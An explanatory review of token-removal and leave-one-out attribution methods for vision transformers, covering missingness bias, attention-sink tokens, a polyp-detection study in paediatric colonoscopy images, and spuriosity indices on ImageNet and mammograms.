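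The most important comparison here is with attention masking, for which the ViT was modified in the same way as in Jain and colleagues' work. Attention masking is equivalent to token removal if the model's prediction is computed from the class token. The table gives the average bias for the three image datasets, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Black patches | Average colour | Attention masking | Retrained model | MCal |
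|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.150 | 0.027 | 0.0088 |
| Breast tissue | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.154 | 0.022 | 0.0043 |

Attention masking lowered the bias slightly on two datasets and raised it on the brain scans. This evidence suggests that removing a token does not reliably reduce missingness bias.

This partly contradicts Jain and colleagues, but their models sorted everyday photographs into 1,000 classes, and a fine-tuned medical model with a handful of classes may react differently to missing patches. Sridhar and colleagues deleted up to 15/16 of the image, whereas 20 deletions from 196 tokens remove only about a tenth. When a large share is removed, the tumor will often be gone, so some of the shift towards "healthy" is correct under any method of removal.

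The very low figures for retraining and MCal need the same careful interpretation. Both methods learn to reproduce the prediction for the complete image, even when the deleted patches contained all the evidence. They can therefore restore the balance of classes without extracting more information from the remaining patches. Greedy removal is meant to show what the model does once the evidence is gone, so a correction that pulls the prediction back towards the original class could hide part of the effect.

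Their results for language models also suggest that shortening a sequence isn't necessarily neutral. On one set of medical questions, deleting words gave a bias of 0.259, compared with 0.189 for replacing them with a placeholder. However, deleting a word shifts the position of every later word, which doesn't happen when a vision transformer keeps its original position embeddings.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

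Suppose there are two classes and a bias of this sort shifts the margin by a fixed amount $b_n$ when any $n$ tokens are missing. Greedy removal would still delete the right token in each round, because all the candidates in a round have the same number of tokens missing and their margins therefore shift by the same amount.

The shift does affect when the search stops. In the polyp example, 20 deletions took the confidence to 0.44, which is a margin of −0.24. If missing tokens alone had shifted the margin by 0.5 towards "no polyp", the margin without that shift would be 0.26 and the confidence 0.56. The model would still predict "polyp", and the removal set would need at least one more token. A shift in the other direction would make the set too large. Since the shift can differ between models, it can also distort comparisons of the sizes of their removal sets.

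Errors that differ between tokens are more harmful, because the search looks for the largest drop in confidence and so favors tokens whose errors add to the drop. For example, if removing each of 190 background patches with no evidence in them changes the confidence by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest drop among them is about 0.027 on average. More often than not, the search would then delete one of these patches before a patch that carries evidence worth 0.02. Running the model again wouldn't reduce these errors, since it returns the same output each time.

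Jain and colleagues delete tokens at random and average the results, so a few tokens could strongly affect the prediction for reasons unrelated to their patches without noticeably changing the average.

### Sink tokens and registers

Sink tokens are the clearest candidates. According to *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, the term "attention sinks" comes from Xiao and colleagues' work on language models, which attend disproportionately to the first tokens of a sequence. Darcet and colleagues found something similar in modern vision transformers, where strange spots in the attention maps came from a few tokens with unusually large norms (vector lengths). These tokens sat on redundant background patches, whose locations varied between images, and held information about the whole image.

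As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues added registers, which are learned tokens that, like the class token, belong to no patch. The model can store its global information in them. The class token and the registers together are the prefix tokens. Jiang and colleagues later found that the sinks appear around the sixth layer and come from a small group of neurons. They could move these neurons' activity into an added register without retraining the model.

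Suppose a patch of plain sky becomes the sink for a photograph. Removing the patch at the input deletes the sky, which hardly matters, but it also deletes the place where the model would have stored its summary of the image. If the model's confidence drops, greedy removal wrongly treats the sky as evidence for the prediction.

### Deleting most of the image at different depths

The authors of that paper, Wyatt and colleagues, tested how much sinks matter with a method they call Monte Carlo Token Pruning. It runs the first $l$ layers on the complete image, keeps about a tenth of the patch tokens at random, and runs the remaining layers on those tokens and the prefix tokens. After 1,000 such draws, each token receives a score:

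$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}[p \mid i \text{ kept}] - \mathbb{E}[p \mid i \text{ removed}]$$

where $p$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted from the complete image. If $p$ averages 0.5 over the draws that keep a token and 0.2 over those that remove it, the token's score is 0.3. A leave-one-out score measures what a token adds when everything else is present. This score measures what it adds when nearly everything else is missing.

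Wyatt and colleagues applied the method to all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, each sized at 336 by 336 pixels and split into 441 patch tokens. They tested eight models: three sizes of DINOv3, LingBot-Vision, DeiT, TIPSv2, EVA-02 and SigLIP 2. The models were trained in several ways, including on labels (DeiT) and on image-text pairs (TIPSv2 and SigLIP 2). In most cases the prediction came from a simple classifier that the researchers trained on complete images.

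Wyatt and colleagues first tested whether a token's rank depends on the layer where it is deleted. They scored the tokens at four depths (0, 3, 6 and 9) and compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Seven models averaged between 0.75 and 0.91, and SigLIP 2 averaged 0.28. These are best-case figures, because every depth used the same random draws. Chance doesn't explain SigLIP 2's low average, because its rankings still correlated at 0.56 to 0.88 when they repeated the test at a single depth with different draws.

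SigLIP 2 is also the only one of the eight without prefix tokens, so its sinks have to form on patch tokens, which the random draws usually delete. Wyatt and colleagues tested this explanation by deleting DINOv3's prefix tokens and by protecting SigLIP 2's five highest-norm patch tokens from deletion. The table shows how often a model kept its prediction with about a tenth of the patch tokens left. In the DINOv3 rows, the prediction comes from the average of the patch tokens, because one of those rows has no class token.

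| Model | Deletion at the input | After 3 layers | After 6 layers | After 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 42.3% | 42.4% | 50.4% | 68.9% |
| DINOv3 | 43.9% | 45.2% | 49.4% | 55.2% |
| DINOv3 without prefix tokens | 0.2% | 0.3% | 3.9% | 36.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.9% | 0.6% | 8.7% | 38.8% |
| SigLIP 2, top five protected | 2.7% | 10.6% | 36.6% | 66.0% |
| SigLIP 2, random five protected | 0.9% | 0.7% | 11.7% | 43.5% |

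Without its prefix tokens, DINOv3 became almost as fragile as SigLIP 2, and the agreement between its rankings at different depths fell from 0.90 to 0.34. Protecting five of 441 tokens more than quadrupled SigLIP 2's stability after six layers, while protecting five random ones did little. Adding an empty register had almost no effect, but stability after six layers rose to 30.9% when Wyatt and colleagues moved the sinks' activity into it, so the benefit came from the stored information rather than the extra token.

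Protecting tokens also changed which parts of the image seemed important. Wyatt and colleagues calculated how much of the positive score fell outside the box around the labelled object, scaled so that an even spread over the whole image gives 1. After six layers, DINOv3 scored 0.30 and SigLIP 2 scored 0.95. With its five top tokens protected, SigLIP 2 fell to 0.36. A map that highlights the background may therefore reflect the loss of the model's working storage during the test, even if the model relies on the object.

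### Removal at the input and removal later on

Greedy token removal deletes tokens before the first layer, when no token has stored anything about the rest of the image. The deletion therefore can't destroy an existing summary, but it can remove a token where one would later form. This is clearest in DINOv3, where deleting the prefix tokens at the input cut stability from 43.9% to 0.2%, even though they held no information about the image yet.

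The patch tokens to protect are also hard to identify at the input. In SigLIP 2, only 3.1% of the final layer's five highest-norm tokens were among the top five after three layers, compared with 80% after six. Early norms therefore barely predict where the sinks will be, which fits the weak result of protection in the first column.

The results are fairly reassuring for models with a class token. DeiT, which was trained on labels, kept more than 40% of its predictions after 90% of its patches were removed from the input. Greedy removal usually deletes far fewer patches and always keeps the class token. It should also keep any registers.

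Token-removal results deserve more suspicion in models without prefix tokens. SigLIP 2 preserved more of its predictions when Wyatt and colleagues deleted fewer tokens, so removing 20 patches is unlikely to cause a general collapse. But the highest scores stayed in the same corners of the image regardless of how many tokens remained. Wyatt and colleagues didn't delete tokens one at a time, so we don't know whether a single missing sink could produce a large leave-one-out score.

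For a suspicious patch, such as a blank corner near the top of a removal set, one can compare removal with masking. Masking keeps the token in the sequence, so the model can still use it for storage. If removing the corner lowers confidence a lot but filling it with blur or the average colour has little effect, the model probably relied on the token more than on the patch's content. The reverse result would suggest that the fill itself caused the drop in confidence.

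Only removing tokens at the input supports a claim about what the model would do without a patch. By a later layer, the tokens have exchanged information, so deleting one does not remove everything the model has taken from its patch. For the seven models with prefix tokens, rankings at the first and last depths still correlated at 0.62 to 0.86, so early and late removal often identify similar regions.

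### Background tokens that hold information about the object

Registers don't remove this mixing. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2026) compared each final patch token with the class token and checked whether the most similar one lay inside the object's bounding box. It did in 68.4% of images for a convolutional ResNet, with the average over the image standing in for the class token, but in only 42.7% for a vision transformer. Adding registers eliminated the unusually large norms, but the figure was still only 41.5%. So background tokens often resemble the model's summary of the image even when none of them has an unusually large norm.

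Shi and colleagues then masked patches in the input image, starting with those whose final tokens were most similar to the class token. They could mask more than half of the patches without lowering accuracy, and in one case accuracy rose by 1.2%. Masking the least similar patches instead made accuracy fall sharply, by up to 60% when 70% of the patches were masked. The background patches themselves were thus dispensable, and their tokens must have received the information about the object from elsewhere.

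Shi and colleagues call this lazy aggregation. They argue that training only on labels for whole images does not require a model to keep information about an object in the object's own tokens, and that attention lets that information spread to any other token. To test the role of attention, they trained a small vision transformer in which tokens could attend only to others within a small window. The share of images whose most similar token was on the object rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Attention over the whole image contributes to the spread, though a less accurate model may also differ in other ways.

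This favours deleting tokens at the input. If the patches that show the bird are missing from the start, the background tokens never receive information from them, and the loss is attributed to the right patches. After several layers, the background tokens may also contain copies of that information. A greedy search at that depth would encounter more redundancy and might return patches of sky for a prediction that was originally based on the bird's feathers.

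The masking test doesn't prove that background tokens can be removed safely, because a masked patch still has a token that the model can use for storage. Removing the tokens instead of masking them would show whether the model needs them.

### Is a shortened sequence a natural input?

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues' claim that a shortened sequence stays within the model's natural input space has some merit. Each remaining token is exactly the vector that the complete image would have produced, and no black square or blurred edge enters the model. Jain and colleagues' retraining test is consistent with this claim, as is Wyatt and colleagues' finding that DINOv3 usually kept its prediction when given only scattered tokens.

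But even if each remaining patch is familiar to a model, the incomplete set may not be. Most classifiers have only received complete grids, except for models pretrained as masked autoencoders, which process only some of the patches during pretraining. Sridhar and colleagues' results for attention masking and the collapse of SigLIP 2 show that some models perform badly when patches are missing. The claim is therefore too strong in general. It may be nearly true of a particular model that has a class token and is missing only a few patches, but it needs to be tested on that model.

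This test takes little computation compared with the search itself. If the removal set has 20 tokens, one can delete 20 others, repeat this a hundred times with different tokens, and average the drop in the margin. In the polyp example, deleting the 20 selected tokens lowered the margin by about 4.8. If deleting other sets of 20 lowers it by 0.1 on average, the number of missing tokens explains very little of the change, but an average drop of 2 would mean the stopping point is unreliable.

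The control sets should have roughly the same shape as the removal set, such as the same cluster of patches moved to another part of the image. Scattered deletions leave part of every region visible, so they may make a model look more tolerant of gaps than it is. Even a well-matched control set will contain some real evidence, so its effect combines lost content with any side effect of removal. A small effect suggests that removal is close to neutral, while a large one means the content of those patches should be examined.

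## The medical-imaging study: polyps in colonoscopy images

The image whose "polyp" confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.44 comes from the only experiment in the Token Insight paper. Kang and colleagues trained four vision transformers to detect polyps, growths on the lining of the bowel. They ran greedy token removal on images with polyps and compared how many deletions it took to change each model's prediction to "no polyp".

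### The images

The study used two datasets, CP-CHILD-A and CP-CHILD-B, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2020) describe in *An improved deep learning approach and its applications on colonic polyp images*. The images come from 1,600 patients at Hunan Children's Hospital in China, whose average age was 3.5 years. Four endoscopists labelled the images by comparing them with pathology findings. They discarded images that were blurred or in which fluid, faeces or food hid the bowel, which left 9,500.

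| Dataset | Endoscope | Training, no polyp | Training, polyp | Test, no polyp | Test, polyp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-CHILD-A | Olympus | 6,200 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| CP-CHILD-B | Fujifilm | 800 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Combined | Both | 7,000 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 300 |

Some of the images without polyps show diseases such as ulcerative colitis, which can look like polyps, and many polyps are only partly in the frame. But a program that always answered "no polyp" would be right for 79% of the combined test images.

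Wang and colleagues split the images at random and don't mention keeping each child's images together. There are about six images per child, so many children probably appear in both the training and test sets. The models may therefore be less accurate on new patients than on the test set.

### Four ways to train the same network

All four models are ViT-B/16 networks with two output classes. One started from random weights and learned only from the colonoscopy images ("from scratch"). The other three had first trained on ImageNet, each in a different way:

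- The supervised model learned to predict ImageNet's class labels.
- DINO uses no labels. It trains a student network to match the output of a teacher network.
- MAE, short for masked autoencoder, also uses no labels. It hides most of an image's patches and trains the network to reconstruct them from the rest.

Kang and colleagues then trained the three pretrained models on the combined polyp data for 25 epochs, or passes through the training images. They trained the from-scratch model for 50 epochs, with a learning rate 35 times as high. The pretrained models reached about 99% accuracy, similar to what Wang and colleagues had reported for convolutional networks, and the from-scratch model reached 95.3%. On the 1,400 combined test images, that would be about 14 errors for each pretrained model and 66 for the from-scratch model.

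### How many deletions each model needed

Flipping the prediction took more token deletions in the MAE and from-scratch models than in the supervised and DINO models, where single tokens had a larger effect. In all four models, confidence fell slowly at first and then steeply.

Kang and colleagues show these results only as plots, with outliers left out, and give no averages in the text. They also don't make clear how many images they used. The text mentions the polyp images in CP-CHILD-B, 100 of which are in the test set, but a caption refers to the whole test set of 300 images.

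They interpret the results in two contradictory ways. They first write that the supervised and DINO models discard fewer tokens "and hence rely on more tokens to make a prediction". In the next paragraph, they write that one model can rely heavily on fewer tokens while another focuses on a broader area, which implies that the supervised and DINO models rely on fewer tokens.

The data fit this later statement better. If a prediction flips after five deletions, the model could not maintain it without those five tokens. If it flips only after 20, the tokens left after 19 deletions still provided enough evidence for the prediction. The earlier statement is probably a slip, though it could be true if a model predicts "polyp" only when 30 patches together show a complete outline. Such a model relies on all 30, but losing any one of them could flip the prediction. All 30 tokens would then have high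 leave-one-out scores for the complete images, but Kang and colleagues don't report those scores.

The larger effect of single tokens is not independent evidence either, because a model whose prediction flips after fewer deletions will usually also have a larger maximum drop. If the confidence starts at 0.99 and has to fall below 0.50, five deletions must lower it by about 0.10 each on average, while 20 deletions need to lower it by only 0.025 each.

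The largest drop is also a poor measure of how much a token matters in the complete image, because each drop depends on which tokens are already missing. In the polyp example, the largest drop, 0.10, did not come until the seventeenth deletion.

### Why the MAE model may be slow to change its prediction

A model may need many deletions because its evidence is spread over a large part of the image. For the MAE model, another possible explanation is that pretraining made it robust to missing tokens, so it may keep predicting "polyp" even if its evidence was in a small area. According to *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), the encoder, the part users later turn into a classifier, skips the hidden patches. With 75% of the patches hidden, a typical share for MAE, it receives only 49 of 196 tokens. MAE pretraining therefore removes far more tokens than the polyp experiment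 does.

This is an inference that Kang and colleagues did not test, and training on complete colonoscopy images may have weakened the effect. Shi and Wang (2023) provide some evidence that it would not disappear. In *Bridging The Gaps Between Token Pruning and Full Pre-training via Masked Fine-tuning*, they dropped tokens in several stages inside ImageNet classifiers, without retraining the classifiers for this. They chose the tokens either at random or by the class token's attention to them.

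| Model | Accuracy with all tokens | With random dropping | With attention-based dropping |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 81.8% | 19.7% | 26.7% |
| MAE, fine-tuned on complete images | 83.3% | 34.4% | 43.3% |
| MAE, fine-tuned on incomplete images | 83.4% | 44.1% | 51.8% |

With all tokens present, DeiT, which was trained on labels, is almost as accurate as the MAE models. With random tokens missing, the MAE model fine-tuned on complete images keeps 41% of its accuracy, while DeiT keeps only 24%. Fine-tuning on complete images seems to reduce MAE's tolerance of missing tokens, as Shi and Wang argue, but much of that tolerance remains. However, their test removed many tokens at random, so MAE's advantage could be smaller when a search deletes a few well-chosen patches.

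A comparison in *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) supports the same conclusion. A DINO model lost 3.9 percentage points of accuracy when patches were missing from the images, while a model of the same size, pretrained with 30% of the patches hidden, lost 2.4 points.

However, the from-scratch model was also slow to flip, even though it wasn't pretrained with missing patches, so such pretraining can't be the only cause of a slow decline. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that vision transformers are generally robust to losing random, foreground or background patches, but this doesn't explain why the from-scratch model was slower than the supervised one. Perhaps 1,100 polyp images were too few to learn the shape of a polyp, and the model relied on colours and textures that many patches share. In that case, its evidence really would be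 spread out. This is a guess, and the different training settings could also be responsible.

### Differences in confidence between the models

The four models may also differ in their confidence before any deletion, which Kang and colleagues don't report. Suppose a model starts with a margin of 4.5 in favour of "polyp", and each deletion lowers the margin by 1. The prediction flips at the fifth deletion, which lowers the confidence from 0.62 to 0.38. A second model with twice the margin at every step also flips at the fifth deletion, but its confidence falls from 0.73 to 0.27. The largest drop from a single token is therefore 0.24 in the first model and 0.46 in the second, although both make the same predictions and respond to the same patches.

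This kind of overconfidence doesn't change the number of deletions, but a general preference for one class does. If a third model's margin is always 2 higher than the first model's, it needs seven deletions instead of five. So the size of single-token effects depends on how sharp a model's probabilities are, and the number of deletions depends on how strongly the model favors "polyp" from the start. Either kind of difference between models could produce part of the reported pattern.

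Repeating the search with masking, which greys out or blurs patches instead of removing them, could help separate spread-out evidence from tolerance of missing tokens. MAE pretraining prepares a model for absent tokens but not for grey or blurred patches. If the MAE model needed more deletions than the supervised model only when tokens were removed, tolerance would be the better explanation. Because masking can also distort predictions, a second test could fine-tune all four models on images with random patches missing. *PatchDropout* (2022) found that this kind of training made models more robust to missing information in every case it tested. If the MAE model still needed the most deletions after fine-tuning, its practice with missing patches would be a less likely cause. But this test would describe the newly trained models, which may use the images differently from the originals.

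Each training method would also need several runs, because Kang and colleagues compare only one model of each kind. Even models with the same architecture and pretraining task can differ in how well they tolerate missing input. In *Growing to See* (Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues, 2026), MAE models that gained layers gradually during training were more robust to masked input than those that had all their layers from the start.

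### Does it find shortcuts?

Kang and colleagues think Token Insight is mainly useful for detecting shortcut learning, in which a model relies on unintended signals in the data. Their evidence is a figure showing seven polyp images and the important tokens for each model. Many of these tokens cover the polyp, but some, particularly in the MAE and from-scratch models, have no medical relevance. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model is using unintended signals.

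But the MAE and from-scratch models also have the largest removal sets. A longer search has more chances to include a token that wasn't needed to flip the prediction. Kang and colleagues did not put tokens back to check for this, so some of the irrelevant tokens may be products of the search. Others may have mattered only because they stored information from elsewhere in the image.

The worked example is more encouraging. Kang and colleagues print the number of every deleted token. If the tokens are numbered row by row from the top left, starting at 1, the 20 deleted tokens form a single connected band from the right edge of the image, near the middle, around to the bottom edge. Random errors would almost never produce such a shape. The band would fit the rim of a polyp that is partly outside the frame in the lower right corner, though the numbers alone can't show what is in those patches.

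Testing shortcut detection properly requires a model with a known shortcut. Researchers could add a small coloured mark to the polyp images in the training set, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the search picks the marked patches. They could then run the same search on a model trained without the mark to count false alarms. Kang and colleagues did not run this test, have clinicians rate the highlighted patches, or compare Token Insight with another explanation method. Ordinary leave-one-out scores might have highlighted the same regions with far fewer forward passes.

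The original datasets label only whole images, so they don't show where the polyps are. Bian, Jiang and Qian (2023) had an experienced endoscopist mark the polyps in 200 CP-CHILD-A images for *The investigation of constraints in implementing robust AI colorectal polyp detection*. With such marks, one could count how many of the tokens removed for each model lie outside the polyp, instead of judging a few examples by eye.

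Greedy removal would have trouble finding one possible shortcut in these datasets. In the training set, 27% of images from the Fujifilm endoscope show a polyp, compared with 11% from the Olympus, and Wang and colleagues note that the Fujifilm images are darker. A model could therefore treat darkness as evidence for a polyp, and the difference in frequency would justify raising the margin by about 1. Nearly every patch would contain this evidence, so deleting 20 of them would leave most of it in place, and the removal set would look normal. Brightening the whole image would be a better test. There is no evidence that the four models use this shortcut, but the example shows that a model may still use a shortcut when its removal set is confined to the polyp.

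### Follow-up work

Searches of preprint titles found one follow-up since January 2025, the ImageNet study by some of the same researchers, and no independent replication. These searches can miss articles in medical journals and would not reveal use in hospitals, so others may still have repeated the experiment or used the method.

The ImageNet study by Kang and colleagues does not repeat the greedy search, but its MAE model again reacts least. Masking the 20 highest-ranked tokens lowered average confidence by 0.20 in the supervised model, 0.21 in DINO and 0.08 in MAE. The study did not include a from-scratch model. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe discarding the masked tokens, so it is unclear whether they overwrote the patches or removed them. If they overwrote them, the result would be some evidence that MAE's slow decline is more than a tolerance of missing tokens. They also acknowledge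 that they have not validated their scores against known spurious correlations.

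## The ImageNet study: single removals at scale

The follow-up study on ImageNet uses only leave-one-out scores from the complete image, which avoids the repeated scoring that makes greedy token removal slow. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) first described this method in *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the revised paper in April 2026 as *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. Its seven authors include all three from the Token Insight paper.

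The aim is to detect spurious correlations, which are signals that often accompany a class in the data without being part of the object, such as a photographer's watermark. If the patches that matter most lie outside the object, the model may be relying on such a signal.

### One removal per token

Single removal takes 196 forward passes per image, plus one for the complete image. The 20 greedy deletions in the polyp example took 3,730 passes. Kang and colleagues ran three models on 38,775 images, for a total of about 23 million passes. Twenty rounds of greedy removal with the same models and images would take about 434 million.

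The 196 scores form a token influence map, which researchers can lay over the image as a heat map. Every token gets a score, including those that a greedy search would never delete. The scores within an image are also easier to compare than greedy drops, because each is measured from the same starting confidence.

However, the map misses tokens that matter only after others are gone, such as the bird's reflection in the earlier five-token example. Kang and colleagues note that Shapley values would include such interactions.

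### Influence outside and inside the box

ImageNet's validation images come with bounding boxes, which are rectangles drawn around the object that gives the image its label. Kang and colleagues sort the tokens into those inside the box and those outside, and compare the two groups with two ratios. The Average Token Spuriosity Index (A-TSI) compares the averages, and the Maximum Token Spuriosity Index (M-TSI) compares the highest scores:

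$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{average influence outside}}{\text{average influence inside}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest influence outside}}{\text{largest influence inside}}$$

They take a value between 0 and 1 to mean that the prediction was based mainly on the object. A value above 1 means that the surroundings had more influence, which they treat as a sign of a spurious correlation.

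Suppose an image has eight tokens. Three are inside the box around a goldfinch and score 0.12, 0.06 and 0.03. Of the five outside, one covers a watermark and scores 0.15, and the others score 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The averages are 0.04 outside and 0.07 inside, so A-TSI is 0.57. M-TSI is 0.15 divided by 0.12, or 1.25. Only M-TSI points to the watermark, because the four weak background tokens lower the average outside the box.

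### How the ratios can mislead

Negative scores can make A-TSI unstable. If the three goldfinch tokens score 0.12, −0.05 and −0.06, their average is only 0.003 and A-TSI jumps to 12. Lowering the last score by 0.02, to −0.08, changes the average to −0.003 and A-TSI to −12, while M-TSI stays at 1.25. The problem is harder to notice when both averages are negative. With −0.01 outside and −0.02 inside, A-TSI is 0.5, which looks good even though removing a patch from either region makes the model more confident on average.

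The 2025 version of the paper avoids negative values by using the absolute value of each change. In the example where A-TSI was 12, this would give 0.52. But it also means that a patch counts as influential evidence even when it is evidence against the class. The published version defines influence as a signed difference, yet its formulas for the two indices keep the symbol that stood for the unsigned difference. Anyone reproducing the results has to find out whether the ratios were calculated from signed or unsigned differences.

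Redundancy can distort both indices even when every score is positive. Suppose a large dog fills 100 patches and the model can do without almost any one of them, so that removing one lowers its confidence by at most 0.001. If removing a watermark in the corner lowers the confidence by 0.003, M-TSI is 3, even though deleting the whole dog would change the prediction and deleting the watermark would not. A watermark repeated in several places could escape detection for the same reason, since removing one copy leaves the others in place.

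Reporting the underlying confidence drops next to the ratio would therefore help. Two extra forward passes would also help, one without the tokens inside the box and one without those outside it. Removing many tokens at once makes side effects a bigger concern, but these passes would at least show whether the model still makes the same prediction without the object.

### Design and main results

The three models are ViT-B/16 networks pretrained with labels, with DINO and with MAE, the same three types of pretraining as in the polyp study. Kang and colleagues set aside 11,221 validation images because the boxes covered more than 160 of the 196 tokens and left hardly any background. Of the remaining images, all three models classified 26,317 correctly, and at least one model got the other 12,458 wrong. (The three groups add up to 49,996, four short of the full validation set.)

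On the images that every model classified correctly, M-TSI averaged 0.64 for the supervised model, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. The table also breaks the results down by the number of tokens inside the box. "Missed" refers to images that at least one model misclassified.

| Tokens in box | Supervised, correct | Supervised, missed | DINO, correct | DINO, missed | MAE, correct | MAE, missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
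| All | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| 1–40 | 0.88 | 1.63 | 0.64 | 1.47 | 0.86 | 1.38 |
| 41–80 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 81–120 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 121–160 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

DINO's low score on the correctly classified images is the most consistent finding. It holds for every object size, and the models rank in the same order on A-TSI, with 0.54 for the supervised model, 0.33 for DINO and 0.61 for MAE. Kang and colleagues suggest that DINO's student-teacher training mostly passes on robust features. They didn't test this explanation, and they compared only one model of each kind.

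MAE's high A-TSI may be an artifact of its small token scores. Removing its most influential token lowered the confidence by only 0.03 on average, half as much as for the supervised model. When all the scores are small, minor fluctuations make up more of each one, and with unsigned scores they push A-TSI towards 1. For example, averages of 0.002 outside and 0.010 inside give an index of 0.20, but if fluctuations add 0.005 to both, it rises to 0.47. This can't explain the gap between the supervised model and DINO, because removing their top tokens had nearly the same effect.

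The values also vary widely between images. The supervised model's M-TSI has a standard deviation of 0.76, larger than its average of 0.64. Because the ratio is rarely negative, this means that a minority of images with very high values pull the average up. Medians would describe a typical image better.

### Are misclassified images more spurious?

Kang and colleagues conclude that correctly classified images contain fewer spurious features than misclassified ones. Their figures support this for DINO at every object size, but for the supervised and MAE models only when the box covers up to 80 tokens. With larger objects, the correctly classified images have the higher M-TSI instead.

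A-TSI doesn't support the general claim either, because again only DINO fits it. Kang and colleagues sort the misclassified images into four groups by the model's confidence. For the supervised model, the groups' average A-TSI ranges from 0.47 to 0.54, no higher than the 0.54 for correctly classified images. For MAE, the averages range from 0.46 to 0.53, below the 0.61 for correctly classified images.

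Another problem is that Kang and colleagues define influence by the confidence in the true class. If they use the same definition for misclassified images, the map does not explain the wrong prediction. Suppose a model labels a goldfinch "canary" and gives "goldfinch" a probability of 0.02. No removal can lower that by more than 0.02, so the index may be a ratio of two tiny numbers. Removing a distracting object in the background might raise "goldfinch" to 0.10, which would count as a large influence with unsigned scores and as a negative one with signed scores.

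This could also partly explain why misclassified images had the highest M-TSI when the model's confidence was below 25%. For the supervised model, M-TSI was 1.13 in that range, compared with 0.77 to 0.87 at higher confidence. Kang and colleagues infer that uncertain models rely more on the background. That may be true, but low confidence also makes the ratio less stable.

### Small objects

In all three models, M-TSI was highest for the smallest objects. Kang and colleagues take this to mean that models rely more on the surroundings when the object takes up little of the image, and that M-TSI detects this reliance well. It seems plausible that a model recognises a ping-pong ball partly by the table and the players.

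But M-TSI would rise for small objects even if the influence scores had nothing to do with the image. If the scores were random, each of the 196 tokens would be equally likely to have the highest one. With 20 tokens in the box, the highest score would be outside it in 176 of 196 cases, or 90%, compared with only 29% for a box of 140 tokens. So part of the pattern comes from the number of tokens inside and outside the box. A fair test would move the box to random places in the same image and measure how much higher the index is than with the real box. A-TSI doesn't have this bias, since it divides by the number of tokens, and on correctly classified images it rises with object size. For the supervised model, it rises from 0.37 for the smallest objects to 0.64 for the largest.

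The highest-scoring classes show why an influential background need not be a fault. Among correctly classified images, "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball" had the three highest average scores in every model, between 2.56 and 4.99. The box around a space bar excludes the rest of the keyboard, but a person would also use the keyboard to recognise the bar. The classes "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard" contain nearly identical photographs, so the label doesn't always identify one object.

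Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring images and found similar reasons. Besides small objects and overlapping classes, they list people who often appear with an object, such as athletes in uniform. They also list inconsistent boxes. For "rapeseed", one box surrounds a few plants and another surrounds the whole field.

When Kang and colleagues replaced the boxes with segmentation masks, which follow the shape of the object, M-TSI mostly rose slightly and A-TSI fell. A tight outline can exclude an influential patch at the object's edge, which raises M-TSI. It also removes uninformative background from the inner group, which raises that group's average and lowers A-TSI. The same prediction can therefore look more or less spurious depending on the outline and the index.

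### Watermarks and mammograms

The study's most persuasive examples are several photographs in which M-TSI is high and the most influential tokens lie on a watermark instead of the labelled object. Keyboards and hockey players can be reasonable evidence for a class, but a watermark is not evidence of what the photograph shows.

Other research makes these examples credible. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) pasted random strings of seven characters onto 998 ImageNet images and tested 20 networks, including a vision transformer. They measured how well each class's logit separated the marked images from the originals. Chinese characters affected the logit for "carton", as researchers already knew, and also those for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Bykov and colleagues compared the same photographs with and without the characters, so they know that the characters caused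 the difference. Kang and colleagues show influence maps for existing watermarks and don't make this comparison.

For a medical example, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned three vision transformers to classify breast masses in VinDr-Mammo, a collection of mammograms. They once describe the images as MRI scans, but mammograms are X-rays. In the examples with low scores, the influential patches were in the breast, while in those with high scores, some were outside it, for instance in fatty tissue of the chest.

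The inner region here is the whole breast, so a low index shows only that the model used the breast, possibly without using the mass at all. The case study consists of selected examples, so it doesn't show how often the models relied on other tissue or whether this led to mistakes. Using an outline of the mass as the inner region would be a stricter test, though some tissue around a mass may also be medically relevant.

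### What the deletion table shows about repeated scoring

Kang and colleagues also compared their ranking with Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients to make a heat map from one layer's activations. For every correctly classified image, they deleted each method's highest-ranked tokens all at once and measured how far the confidence fell. The table gives the average drops.

| Tokens deleted | Supervised, Grad-CAM | Supervised, token influence | DINO, Grad-CAM | DINO, token influence | MAE, Grad-CAM | MAE, token influence |
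|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

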